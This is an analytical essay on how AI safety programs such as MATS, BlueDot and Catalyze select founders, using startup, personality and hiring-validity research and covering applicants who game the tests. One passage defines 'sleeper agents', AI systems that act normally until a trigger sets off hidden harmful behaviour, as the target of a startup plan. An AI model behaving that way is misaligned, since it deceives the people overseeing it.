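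Whether a funder should prefer a bold project to a cautious one depends partly on how likely the bold one is to do harm. Suppose a cautious project is certain to do 1 unit of good, while a bold one has a 10 percent chance of doing 30 units and otherwise achieves nothing. The bold project does 3 units of good on average, so a funder who cares about the average should prefer it. If the bold project also has some chance, *p*, of doing 30 units of harm, its average becomes 3 − 30*p*, which is below 1 once *p* is more than 1 in 15. Funding a hundred such projects doesn't help, because a large portfolio only makes the average result more predictable.

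Cleo also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action that affects everyone, the person who goes ahead tends to be the one who most overestimated its benefits, even if everyone else judged it harmful. Recruiting bold founders who ignore the consensus would make this worse.

Kidd answered, in effect, that *p* is small, because so many people and so much money are already pushing AI forward that a small safety startup can hardly make things much worse. He made exceptions for a new company building frontier models, a toxic advocacy group, and perhaps startups that sell training environments to AI developers. He also thinks many startups would fail in a healthy field.

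The best evidence against Kidd in the thread is an anecdote from a commenter who helped recruit at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, in 2018–2020. The commenter said the clearest effect they had on any participant was on someone who arrived uninterested in AI safety, left intending to work on it, and a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimated that about 2 percent of MATS alumni do that kind of work at leading AI companies. Another 22 percent or so work on safety at for-profit companies, and some of his critics would count part of that as harm too. So even people who agree on the facts may give very different values for *p*.

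Kidd and Cleo disagree partly because they use "risk" differently. Kidd is mostly describing people who will leave a secure career and stake their reputation on something that may fail. Cleo is worried about organizations that do damage. A founder can be willing to lose her salary and reputation and still refuse to start a project that might speed up dangerous AI. That combination would probably satisfy both of them, but no program in the table lists it. MATS may mean the second trait by "principled".

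### Reluctant founders

A commenter on Kidd's post described a type of founder that programs may be missing, the "reluctant founder". Reluctant founders are researchers who see work that needs doing, can't do it all themselves, and so build a team. The commenter put them at the opposite end of a spectrum from people who think of themselves as founders and want to assemble an army of researchers.

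The commenter distrusted the first group because people whose main ambition is to run a large organization will drift toward work that suits their funder and the big AI companies. AI safety charities have no customers, so their decisions are shaped by funders, the companies and opinion in the San Francisco Bay Area, which the companies strongly influence. Growing fast also takes a great deal of money, which in late 2025 came mostly from Coefficient Giving. The commenter was more hopeful about people roughly 70 percent of the way toward the research end, who have some research taste and judgment of their own, but didn't think Kidd's proposals, such as podcasts about founders and networking events, would attract them.

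Kidd agreed that a field can crowd around a few familiar agendas. To counter this, MATS includes some mentors for the sake of diversity and puts people who disagree on the committee that chooses them. He also has some evidence that founders will come forward when asked. About 10 percent of MATS alumni have founded something, and he says he did little to encourage this beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting anyone interested to speak to him. He doesn't claim credit, since he expects that most already wanted to found something. The figure also depends on what counts as founding "something", and researchers persuaded by a short talk may not have been very reluctant.

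If good founders tend to be reluctant, a public call for founders is a poor way to find them. Some programs have arrangements that might suit them better. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that inviting a friend to a trial week is a much smaller request than inviting them to co-found an organization, and it is also a much smaller request to make of a researcher who isn't sure she wants to run anything. Halcyon approaches people one at a time, but its mentors at MATS ask for fellows with "a desire to create", which would put off the researchers this commenter had in mind.

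A founder's reluctance to run an organization can also harm it. The Redwood executive admitted to being more interested in new intellectual work than was best for Redwood, and thought the field's status system made this worse. A founder who would rather do research may put off a difficult conversation with an employee, or hire too late. A generalist co-founder can take over some of that work but can't make all of the decisions.

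### Where some founders came from

Short biographies published by organizations and programs show that their leaders took varied routes. MATS's page on its former fellows covers Apollo and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems change during training. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* gives McCormick's background, and BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* is an interview with Kidd. Catalyze described its team and advisers when raising money.

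| Organization | Founder or early leader | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | Paused a PhD to join MATS, where he developed his agenda |
| Timaeus | Jesse Hoogland | MATS fellow; helped organize two conferences that led to the agenda Timaeus pursues |
| Timaeus | Stan van Wingerden | Chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading fund; machine-learning researcher |
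| MATS | Ryan Kidd | PhD in physics; ran a university effective altruism group for three years |
| BlueDot Impact | Dewi Erwan | Effective altruism organizing in Cambridge |
| Halcyon Futures | Mike McCormick | Early investor in several startups that reached billion-dollar valuations |
| Catalyze Impact | Alexandra Bos | Led a small nonprofit that ran TEDx events; reached about the top 3 percent of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship |

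The two research organizations had leaders who had been through a research program, and the other four had people with experience in organizing or investing. This fits Kidd's eventual position. Hoogland and Hobbhahn also seem to have had their agendas before their organizations, as a reluctant founder would. That doesn't show that either man was reluctant, and Hobbhahn had publicly called for more organizations.

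The biographies also suggest that personal connections mattered. Hobbhahn told MATS that starting an organization is hard partly because the founding members need to know and trust each other, and that Apollo's founding members got to know and trust each other at MATS. Kidd says that connections made at a workshop Lightcone held in the winter of 2021–22 helped MATS grow. None of the programs lists connections as a criterion, but an applicant who has them will find it easier to get references, find a partner and get funders to listen.

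None of the three organizations Catalyze highlighted from its pilot clearly pairs a researcher with a pure generalist, the combination it had planned for in 2023. An engineer who had worked at Meta and Amazon started Luthien, which is turning one of Redwood's research ideas into a product. Two people with careers in digital risk management, one with a background in AI and the other in software, started Wiser Human. A computer science postdoc and a former data scientist who had founded something before started Coordinal Research. Most of these five founders would fit the all-rounder profile that Catalyze added in 2024, but Catalyze picked these examples from 11 organizations, so the others may look different.

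This evidence can't show which backgrounds make a good founder. MATS and Catalyze feature people who did well and who credit the program, and the table leaves out everyone whose organization failed. An unknown number of people who ran a student group, interrupted a PhD or worked at a trading fund have tried to start an AI safety organization and given up. If the people who gave up had the same backgrounds as the founders in the table, those backgrounds don't predict success. Checking this would require finding founders who closed their organizations or never raised money, and few of them have biographies online.

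## Do a founder's background and personality predict success?

Few records exist of AI safety founders who gave up, but large databases of commercial startups list thousands of young companies, their founders and what became of them. Researchers have found links in this data between a founder's background or personality and the company's results, but most of the links are modest, and much of the data covers only companies that investors had already chosen to fund.

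### Founders who have succeeded before

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. They estimated the chance of success for founders with different histories, controlling for factors including the company's industry, age, location and stage of development. Lerner (2010), a co-author, gave slightly different figures when he summarized the work in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*.

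| Founder's history | Chance of success, counting each founder | Chance of success, counting each company | Lerner's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 20.9% | 17.1% | 18% |
| Earlier company failed | 21.8% | 21.3% | 20% |
| Earlier company succeeded | 30.3% | 30.7% | 30% |

Going by the first column, a fund that backed 20 founders with an earlier success could expect about six of them to succeed again, against about four out of 20 first-time founders. An earlier success helps, but most of these founders would still fail by this measure. An earlier failure helps much less, adding about four percentage points when each company counts once and almost nothing when each founder counts once. This gives little support to Kidd's claim that people learn founding mostly by doing it, at least when the first attempt failed.

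Founders who have succeeded once may succeed again because they are better than others, or because people treat them as better. Engineers would rather join a company whose founder has already succeeded, and customers would rather buy from it. That help alone could produce a second success.

To separate these explanations, Gompers and colleagues split each success into two parts. The first, market timing, is the advantage of starting a company in a good industry and year. For example, 52 percent of the computer startups founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. The second is how much better a company did than others from the same industry and year, which reflects its management and the quality of its idea. Market timing was the better predictor of a founder's next success, and founders who timed the market well once tended to do it again, so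 it looks like a skill.

Founders who timed their first company well also outperformed their peers with their second, but founders who outperformed their peers with their first company were no better at timing the next one. If general ability explained the first result, early outperformance should also have predicted good timing. Gompers and colleagues conclude that reputation partly explains why good timers do better later, because a founder known for good timing attracts better staff, suppliers and customers.

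Reputation probably matters at least as much in AI safety, where a small circle of funders and employers share opinions about people. A well-known founder may do better partly because people expect them to. That is still a reason to back them, but it doesn't help an incubator recognize ability in someone with no reputation yet.

The timing result also gives weak support to Habryka's view that a founder needs to know which problems matter, since choosing the right industry and year predicted success better than running the company well. But in this study, a good industry and year is one in which many companies went public. The nearest equivalent in AI safety may be a topic that funders currently like. Founders who are good at spotting such topics will raise money easily, which is what worried Kidd's critics.

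The sample leaves out everyone who never raised venture capital, and investors presumably turned down many people who wanted a second try. Those who failed and then got money again were probably the more impressive failures, so 22 percent may be too high for failed founders in general. Gompers and colleagues also checked whether previously successful founders did better only because investors knew more about them. The advantage held for founders who started again within three years, when investors had had little time to learn about them, and was no larger when the same investors backed both companies.

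There is therefore some evidence for Catalyze's original preference for generalists who had built a successful company, but such people are rare. Only 708 founders in the sample had started more than one venture-backed company, and 37 percent of them had succeeded the first time, so only about 3 percent of all founders in the sample had a first success and then started another company. AI safety is a much younger field, so it must have very few people who have built one successful safety organization and want to start another.

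### Age and experience in the industry

Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, tested the popular idea that the best founders are young. They combined US administrative records on firms, workers and owners, so their sample didn't depend on which companies had attracted venture capital. Among the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies, founders were 45.0 years old on average when they started the company. The average was similar in high-technology sectors, in startup hubs, and for companies that made a successful exit, usually a sale or public listing.

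This average counts against the belief that great founders are usually young, but it doesn't by itself show that a 45-year-old has a better chance than a 30-year-old. To know that, we would need the success rate at each age. If most people who start companies are in their forties, most of the successful ones will be too, even if age makes no difference. The finding on experience does concern success rates. Founders who had worked in the same specific industry as their startup succeeded much more often.

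Neither finding shows that age or experience causes success. Older founders may do better because they have had longer to save money and meet people. Experienced founders usually have a good job to leave, and may leave it only for an unusually promising idea. Even a large advantage can also leave the chance of success low. The fastest-growing group is defined as the top one in 1,000 companies, so if experience made founders five times as likely to reach it (a made-up figure), 199 out of 200 experienced founders still wouldn't.

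For AI safety, this evidence fits Neel's advice to get some time in the field first better than the hope that an able outsider can learn on the job. But it isn't obvious what counts as the same industry. A founder who wants to sell security tools to AI companies can draw on years in computer security, and the MATS stream for assurance companies looks for that kind of background. There may be no established industry to have experience in for someone starting a research group around a new agenda, as Hobbhahn did with Apollo.

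### Personality

Personality researchers often measure five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). They usually do this with a questionnaire, but it's hard to get thousands of founders to fill one in, so two large studies from 2023 estimated the traits from what founders had written on Twitter.

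McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, used an IBM service to score the personalities of founders listed on Crunchbase, an online directory of startups, based on their tweets. Their main analysis covered 21,187 companies. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, bought another company or been bought, and 3,442 companies (16 percent) met that definition.

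McCarthy and colleagues' software could tell founders from employees with 82.5 percent accuracy using only their personality scores. Founders scored higher on adventurousness (a liking for variety and new things) and activity level, and lower on modesty. The founders were 4,400 people whose companies had raised more than $100,000, and the employees came from 112 occupations whose members hardly ever start companies, such as cashier, zoologist and detective. So the test shows that funded founders write differently from people in jobs like these. But an incubator has to tell promising founders from unpromising ones, and most of its applicants probably look like founders on these traits already.

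McCarthy and colleagues also compared successful startups with the rest, which is closer to what an incubator needs. The founding teams of successful startups scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. But each team's score on a trait was that of its highest-scoring member. Larger teams usually have higher maximum scores, and they succeeded more often in the sample, so part of the gap would appear even if personality made no difference.

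Next, they sorted the founders into six personality types. After adjusting for other factors, they found that three trios of types were more than twice as likely to succeed as other combinations. One was an "Operator" with two "Developers", which might sound like a generalist founder working with two researchers. But the names describe personalities, and the jobs closest to the Operators' typical scores include service manager and bicycle mechanic. Six types can form 56 different trios, so a few would probably look strong by chance. It would be unwise to match applicants this way until the same trios come out on top in new data.

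It's also unclear whether personality leads to success or the reverse. McCarthy and colleagues argue that personality is stable in adults, so it must have shaped the company. But they measured personality through tweets, and they cite research suggesting that a business failure can change how entrepreneurs write. If some of the tweets date from after a company had done well, the success may have caused their confident tone.

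Freiberg and Matz (2023), in *Founder personality and entrepreneurial outcomes*, avoided this problem by using tweets from the two years before each company's founding. They trained their model on 65,598 people who had taken a personality test through a Facebook app, then applied it to the founders in 10,541 pairs of founder and startup. Columbia Business School, where both worked, summarizes the results:

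- More neurotic founders raised about $90,000 less in their first funding round, from fewer investors, and were 16 percent less likely to reach an exit, here a sale or public listing.
- More conscientious founders raised about $170,000 more, but were 15 percent less likely to reach an exit.
- Openness and agreeableness each went with a 5 percent higher chance of raising a first round, and with nothing after that.
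- Extraversion made no significant difference to any outcome.

A chart from Columbia Business School gives the traits in standard deviations, so these figures seem to compare an average founder with one who scores above roughly 84 percent of founders. The effects are small for such a large difference in personality. If 16 percent is a proportional change and an average founder had a 10 percent chance of an exit, the more neurotic founder would have an 8.4 percent chance. Using earlier tweets rules out the possibility that success changed the writing, but not other causes. For example, a calm person who tweets confidently before founding anything may also have rich friends or a secure job to return to.

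The two studies also found opposite results for conscientiousness, even though both used data from Crunchbase and Twitter. McCarthy and colleagues found it was higher in successful teams, while Freiberg and Matz found that it reduced the chance of an exit. McCarthy and colleagues used the top score in each team, Freiberg and Matz used the individual founder's score, and the two studies defined success differently. If choices like these can reverse the result, a program shouldn't rank applicants by conscientiousness.

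*Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* cites earlier research in which the Big Five personality traits explain only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in entrepreneurial performance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation that strong would be useful if it held for new applicants, but researchers usually calculate such figures for people whose results they already know, and predictions for new people tend to be less accurate.

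### Why a common trait is a weak guide

Even a trait that most successful founders share may be of little use for choosing them. Suppose 500 people apply to an incubator, and 25 of them would build a useful organization if admitted, a base rate of 5 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of those 25 are adventurous, compared with 40 percent of the other applicants. The table shows what happens if staff shortlist the adventurous applicants, or use software as accurate as the software McCarthy and colleagues built to tell founders from employees.

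| Who is on the shortlist | People on it | People who would succeed | Share who would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Adventurous applicants | 210 | 20 | 10% |
| Applicants picked by the software | 76 | 19 | 25% |

Someone who studied only the 25 successful founders would see that four in five were adventurous, and might well recommend selecting for that trait. Doing so would double the success rate, but nine out of ten people on the shortlist would still fail, and the incubator would turn away five founders who would have succeeded. If it filled 10 places at random from the shortlist, it would get about one successful founder per round instead of one every two rounds. It would take many rounds to tell from the results whether the criterion was helping.

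The last row is very optimistic. It assumes that the software could separate good applicants from the rest as well as it separated funded founders from people in jobs that rarely lead to founding, and nobody has tested that. Even then, three out of four people on the shortlist would fail.

The traits may also be too common to narrow the field much. UNSW's *Founder personality could predict start-up success* (2023) reports McCarthy's estimate, made separately from the study, that 8 percent of people worldwide, or hundreds of millions, may have personality traits that could make them successful founders. The share is likely to be much higher among an incubator's applicants.

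A database that misses failed companies can exaggerate how much a founder's trait helps. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that Crunchbase probably underrepresents companies that fail, especially early on, and that some may delete their profiles. Suppose adventurous founders start riskier companies, which either do very well or disappear within months. The database will then contain most of the adventurous founders who succeeded but few of those who failed, and adventurousness will look more helpful than it is.

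Studying only funded companies can also hide a trait's benefit or even make it look like a drawback. Freiberg and Matz could measure exits only among startups that had already raised money. If investors usually reject disorganized founders, the few who got funded probably had another strength, such as an outstanding product. Comparing them with well-organized founders who had ordinary products would make conscientiousness look harmful. This might explain part of Freiberg and Matz's odd result, though they suggest instead that careful planners may find it harder to adapt when a market changes quickly.

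### What carries over to research nonprofits

Nonprofits can't sell shares or go public, so most of the outcomes in these studies have no direct equivalent for them. Growth is a poor substitute, because a research organization can triple its staff on grants without producing anything useful. The studies also don't measure harm, so a startup that speeds up dangerous technology and then goes public counts as a success in all of them. They therefore can't test Cleo's argument for caution, which depends on how much damage a project might do.

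Raising money is the one outcome that startups and nonprofits clearly share, but it reflects funders' preferences as well as founders' ability. Government subsidies for startups are probably the closest commercial parallel to grants. Chapman and Hottenrott, who studied these subsidies, knew of no earlier work on how founders' personalities affect who gets them. They suggest that personality could influence both which founders seek a subsidy and which founders officials prefer.

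Startup investors can learn from later results that they favored the wrong founders. Freiberg and Matz found that conscientious founders raised more money but had fewer exits. Grantmakers in AI safety rarely get such clear feedback. If they favor confident founders who present well, those founders will keep winning grants, and anyone who later studies the field will find that confidence predicts success.

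Low modesty was one of the traits that most distinguished funded startup founders from employees, and it may well help somebody raise money or recruit. But the founder of a research nonprofit also has to notice when the research is going wrong, often without a customer or a mentor to point it out. A program that copied the startup results would select for something close to the opposite of the scout mindset that Catalyze prefers.

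The findings on experience and earlier success probably carry over better, because the likely reasons for them aren't specific to business. People who have worked in a field know its problems and whom to hire, and people who have already built something find it easier to attract others. An incubator could reasonably give some weight to both, as long as it doesn't rule out founders who lack them. McCarthy and colleagues say that nonprofits and research teams still need study, so the case for using personality scores in those settings is weaker.

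These researchers did not study concern about AI risk, which nearly every program asks for. The closest trait is altruism, which the Big Five model treats as part of agreeableness. In Freiberg and Matz's data, agreeableness slightly improved the odds of a first funding round and had no effect afterward. Altruism is a willingness to help other people, and a very helpful founder might still drop a project on catastrophic risk if a funder offered more money for something else.

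## How do programs test applicants, and what do the tests reveal?

Background and personality predict founders' success only weakly, so programs also look at what applicants can do. They read applicants' writing, set tasks, hold interviews, ask others about the applicants, and sometimes watch them work for weeks. Most of these tests come from hiring or research fellowships. But a founder also has to choose a problem, work without supervision, persuade people and change course when a plan fails, and a test of research skill reveals little about those abilities. No AI safety program seems to have published a comparison of founders' selection scores with what they later built, so the best evidence comes from hiring and MATS's research fellowship.

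### What hiring research shows

Psychologists judge a hiring test by its predictive validity, the correlation between a score given at selection and later performance. A validity of 0 means the score is no help, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most of the usual validity estimates were too high.

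Many estimates of how well tests predict job performance fell by 0.10 to 0.20 when Sackett and colleagues dropped statistical corrections they thought unjustified. Researchers can compare scores with performance only for people who got the job. If the employer used the test to choose them, they all scored fairly well, and the narrow range of scores makes the test look weaker than it is, so researchers had raised their estimates to compensate. But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Those employees' scores covered nearly the full range and needed little correction.

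The figures in the table come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and include two later updates. The last column again uses the invented pool of 500 applicants, 25 of whom would build a useful organization. It shows what share of the top 25 scorers would succeed if each test worked as well for founders as for employees, and if scores and ability both followed a bell curve.

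| Test | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Top 25 scorers who would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview: same questions for all, scored to a set standard | .51 | .42 | 20% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 19% |
| Work sample: doing part of the job | .54 | .33 | 15% |
| Assessment center: simulated exercises in front of trained observers | .37 | .33 | 15% |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31, or .23 in studies since 2000 | 11–14% |
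| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 10% |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | 7% |

Picking at random would give a 5 percent success rate, so even a weak test is better than nothing. But four out of five people chosen by the best test would still fail. The tests that resemble the job predict success best, which is a reason to be wary of selecting for general traits such as grit. Years of experience hardly help predict success, though they are among the easiest criteria to put in an advertisement.

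A test's quality also depends on how carefully people design and run it. The validity of structured interviews averages .42 but typically ranges from .18 to .66, so a badly made one may be no better than a casual chat. Combining tests makes up for some of this. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of .47 across every combination of up to five common tests.

Other psychologists have replied that existing employees' scores can also fall in a narrow range. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can matter, but only if the employer had used a very similar test and hired at most one in ten applicants. If such hiring was more common than they think, the true values lie between the old and new estimates.

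Performance as a founder is probably harder to predict than performance in these jobs. The studies measured overall job performance, often with ratings, and ratings of managers are less reliable than ratings of other staff (.46 against .61). A founder has no manager to rate them. An employer can test applicants on part of a known job, but a founder may spend one month choosing a problem and the next raising money or negotiating a lease. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs that people learn after they are hired. If Kidd is right that people learn founding mostly by doing it, this rules out two of the better tests for most first-time founders.

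### Written applications and problem statements

Applicants usually start with a form. The general application to MATS takes one or two hours, and a language model does much of the reading. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round. The model screened out the one in ten who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against written standards, which removed 60 percent of them. Mentors chose from the remaining 804, and 126 people got offers.

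On MATS's largest research track, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. A track for founders would need weights closer to the reverse, with soft skills counting most. MATS started its founding track only in autumn 2026, so it's too early to know how well its selections turned out.

For the research tracks, MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. This analysis is unsigned, and it isn't clear that MATS endorses it. The applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, which corresponds to correlations of about .3 to .6. That is roughly what we would expect from several tests combined, based on the hiring research. The figures may be too high if the analysis used the same fellows to build the prediction formula and to check it.

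A research application mostly records what someone has already done, so it doesn't show whether they can choose a problem. BlueDot Impact planned to select people using the problem statements they wrote in its AGI Strategy Course. These statements test that ability more directly, because they show which risk an applicant picked and whether the applicant can explain how it would lead to harm.

But the course also teaches people how to do this, so a good statement may only show that somebody was a good student. The staff who mark it designed the course, and they may mark down an applicant who sees the risks differently. That matters if, as one of Kidd's critics argued, the best founners notice problems that everyone else has missed. BlueDot hasn't published how the people who wrote the best statements did afterward.

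### Test tasks and interviews

A test can strongly influence who gets in without predicting how well they do. Some MATS mentors use CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Yet among the fellows, coding scores were almost uncorrelated with mentors' ratings, and the MATS analysis recommends using the test less or dropping it.

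That may go too far. Mentors used the test to choose fellows, so the fellows' scores fall in a narrow range, which could hide some of the test's value, much as studying only funded startups can hide the value of a trait. The result still suggests that among people who can code reasonably well, a higher score matters little.

Another MATS test comes closer to measuring judgment by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on 393 people who took it. Mentors ranked 47 percent of those in the top score band as people they would take, compared with 12 percent of those in the bottom band. But mentors seem to have known the scores, which may have influenced their choices, and nobody has yet compared the scores with the fellows' later work.

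Some mentors ask for much more. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that Neel Nanda sets a task of about ten hours. Kidd considers it extremely good at finding very good people, though he gave no figures. A long task also favors applicants who can spare ten hours for a program that will probably reject them.

In all of these tasks, the program chooses the problem. Incubators outside AI safety have tried tasks and questions that are closer to founding. AIM, which runs the Charity Entrepreneurship program, sets test tasks instead of requiring a particular background. It also asks applicants for permission to share their results with other organizations, so that rejected applicants may still benefit from the work.

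Theory of Change Makers, a nonprofit incubator for Spanish-speaking Latin America, chose 20 people from nearly 200 applicants through interviews and trial tasks. Many applicants proposed organizations that would tackle poverty, education, health and the environment all at once. When staff explained why it is better to start with a single intervention, virtually all of them agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are willing to change course, because applicants have a reason to agree with the person who decides on their application. Programs could set a harder test by giving applicants contrary evidence halfway through a task, then checking whether they revise the plan when the evidence is strong and defend it when the evidence is weak.

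At the end of the interview, staff tested persuasion by telling every applicant about the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and asking what they would say to a donor choosing between it and their own future organization. In one of the best answers, the applicant admitted that the money could buy a thousand nets, then pointed out that somebody had once taken a risk on the foundation too. Few research interviews would show an applicant's skill at persuasion, and asking everyone the same question let staff compare the answers.

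Founders need to persuade donors, but a persuasive founder can raise money for a bad project as easily as for a good one. Persuasive applicants can also win over interviewers, which is one reason to score answers against a standard agreed in advance. Catalyze staff interview applicants and decide together whom to admit, while Constellation relies on one or two conversations. Neither has published its questions. If these interviews are informal, hiring research suggests they are about half as useful as structured ones.

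### References, and the advantage of being known

Referees can describe how an applicant behaved over several years without close supervision, which a test lasting a few hours can't show. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for letters, so their answers are easier to compare.

The employers and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 put little weight on ordinary academic praise, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from a mentor they trusted that assessed research taste, speed, communication and independence separately.

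More detailed forms may not help much. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four qualities, but according to the MATS analysis, one overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the ratings. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow seems to rate everything highly. A general impression would hide the difference between a prospective founder's excellent research and poor ability to work alone. It might work better to ask for an example of something the person started and finished without being told to.

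References also favor people who already know the right referees. In the same analysis, a reference from an AI safety organization helped an applicant's chances of selection more than any other kind. But it predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and most of that effect disappeared after accounting for the rest of the application. Knowing someone in the field therefore seems to have helped applicants get in more than it helped MATS predict who would do well.

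The effect is probably stronger for founders, who have less else to show. Kidd told Haimes that researchers have a standard path, which is to publish a good paper and get a reference from a top researcher, but that the path for founders is "not at all clear". He thinks founders really need references. He also described MATS as a "chain of trust", in which experts help choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. The people choosing at each step know more about their picks than MATS staff could, but they can also pass on their own tastes and friendships. Kidd advises people in the US who want a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, but Haimes lives in Colorado and can't or doesn't want to move.

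Suppose that 50 of the 500 applicants know somebody whom staff trust, and that 5 of those 50 would succeed. A program that considered only these 50 would double its success rate from 5 to 10 percent, but it would miss 20 of the 25 good founders. That may be sensible for a program with ten places. If every program does it, though, the same 50 people will get all the offers. BlueDot's $2,000 referral payment could widen this group slightly by giving people a reason to think beyond their close friends, but it still favors applicants who know someone.

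### Trials, from a weekend to a year

MATS's interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone above all else, but they disagreed about how long it has to last. Some said that three-month projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people, though the research would suffer. Cutting three months to four weeks would by itself allow only about three times as many, so they must also be assuming larger groups.

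Three months at MATS can give a misleading picture of how independently a fellow works. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager weekly, so a fellow who depends on these meetings can look much like one who doesn't. The optional extension of 6 to 12 months is a better test of independence, but MATS accepts roughly 80 percent of applicants for it, so it filters out few people.

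The founding track gives fellows more chances to make mistakes. MATS says that fellows in the stream run by BlueDot's Dewi Erwan spend the first week or two deciding what to do and the rest of the program doing it. Those who want to start a company should finish with a first strategy that they can use to recruit a team and raise money. They then find out whether strangers will join or fund the company, a more independent test than a mentor's rating. Erwan's regular feedback and introductions will still make some fellows look more capable than they are.

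Other programs start with a much shorter test. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety hackathons, lets people try a weekend of research without leaving their jobs. It invites the best into a "studio" lasting four to six weeks, and the best of those into a fellowship of four to six months. This gives the most supervision to people who have already produced something, but selecting on research output can easily miss good managers.

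BlueDot's Incubator Week is probably the closest thing the field has to an assessment center. In the second version, BlueDot expected participants to call leading experts on their problem by the end of Tuesday and pitch for funding on Friday. Calling strangers for advice tests something a written application can't. Sackett and colleagues cite evidence that assessment centers predict performance better when the observers include both psychologists and managers. BlueDot planned something slightly similar by inviting outside experts to the pitches.

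The first week, with seven participants, showed staff things that the applications hadn't. Staff could tell on day one that no two participants would found something together. One person went from a first thought on Tuesday to a compelling pitch on Friday. Two others arrived wanting to sell AI agents and left with a plan to stop "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally until something triggers hidden harmful behavior. Founders need to be able to change course like this, but we would also expect it from people who have spent a week with a potential funder that cares about AI risk.

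Although staff watched the trial closely, they weren't sure at the end of the week whether they had met their goal of finding a pair ready to build something. About a month later, BlueDot had given £50,000 to Exona, a startup that came out of the group and works on pricing the risks of AI models, and Exona had raised more money elsewhere.

### Can applicants game the tests?

If many people want a place and know what the staff are looking for, some will learn to appear to have it. Habryka and Kidd argued about whether this has happened at MATS. Kidd said that the bar for admission had risen with every program. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 percent in the summer of 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage). He also said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved.

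Habryka, who saw a decline, argued that MATS had become the main target for people trying to get into the field, so he would expect its acceptance rate to fall if more applicants were shaping themselves to fit its tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it.

The acceptance rate doesn't settle the argument, because it falls whenever applications grow faster than places. It would be good evidence if the applicant pool had stayed the same. In that case, with a combined validity of .42, choosing the top 4.3 percent instead of the top 33 percent would raise the average fellow from about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations above the average applicant. But the pool grew and changed, and one commenter suggested that people who had cared about AI safety for years had mostly applied to the earlier programs.

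The admissions data raise doubts about Kidd's argument. In the MATS analysis, the average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, and the coding scores he cited barely correlated with those ratings. However, the ratings may have risen before the sixth cohort. Mentors may also compare fellows with other recent fellows, which would keep ratings flat even as standards rose. The ratings don't confirm Habryka's view either. He complained that many fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, and mentors may not notice this when they rate research.

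Founder programs are more exposed to faking because they select for qualities that are easy to claim. An applicant can learn within a few days to sound worried about AI and to describe a past failure as proof of grit. It's harder to fake a finished project or a friend who is willing to quit a job to join.

AI has made written tests easier to fake. MATS forbids applicants to use language models unless a task allows it, and may disqualify those who do. In summer 2026, 393 people took the MATS research-taste test, and MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by unflagged applicants in the top band. Mentors ranked only three of the 24. An undetected cheater with a similar score would have landed in the top band, so the test may now partly measure how well people hide their use of AI.

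A ban on AI tools is also an odd fit for founders, who will use them every day. Kidd credited ChatGPT as co-author of his post arguing that the field undervalues founders, and MATS itself uses a language model to score applications. A program needs to know whether a problem statement reflects the applicant's own judgment. It could let applicants write however they like, then ask in an interview why they chose the problem and what would make them drop it.

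### Small grants as a further test

Funders can also test founders by giving them a little money and seeing what they do with it. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that venture capital works this way. Even experienced investors can't tell in advance which startups will succeed. About 55 percent of the American startups that raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors, while the best 6 percent produced about half the total return. So investors start small, stop funding most companies, and put much more into the few that do well.

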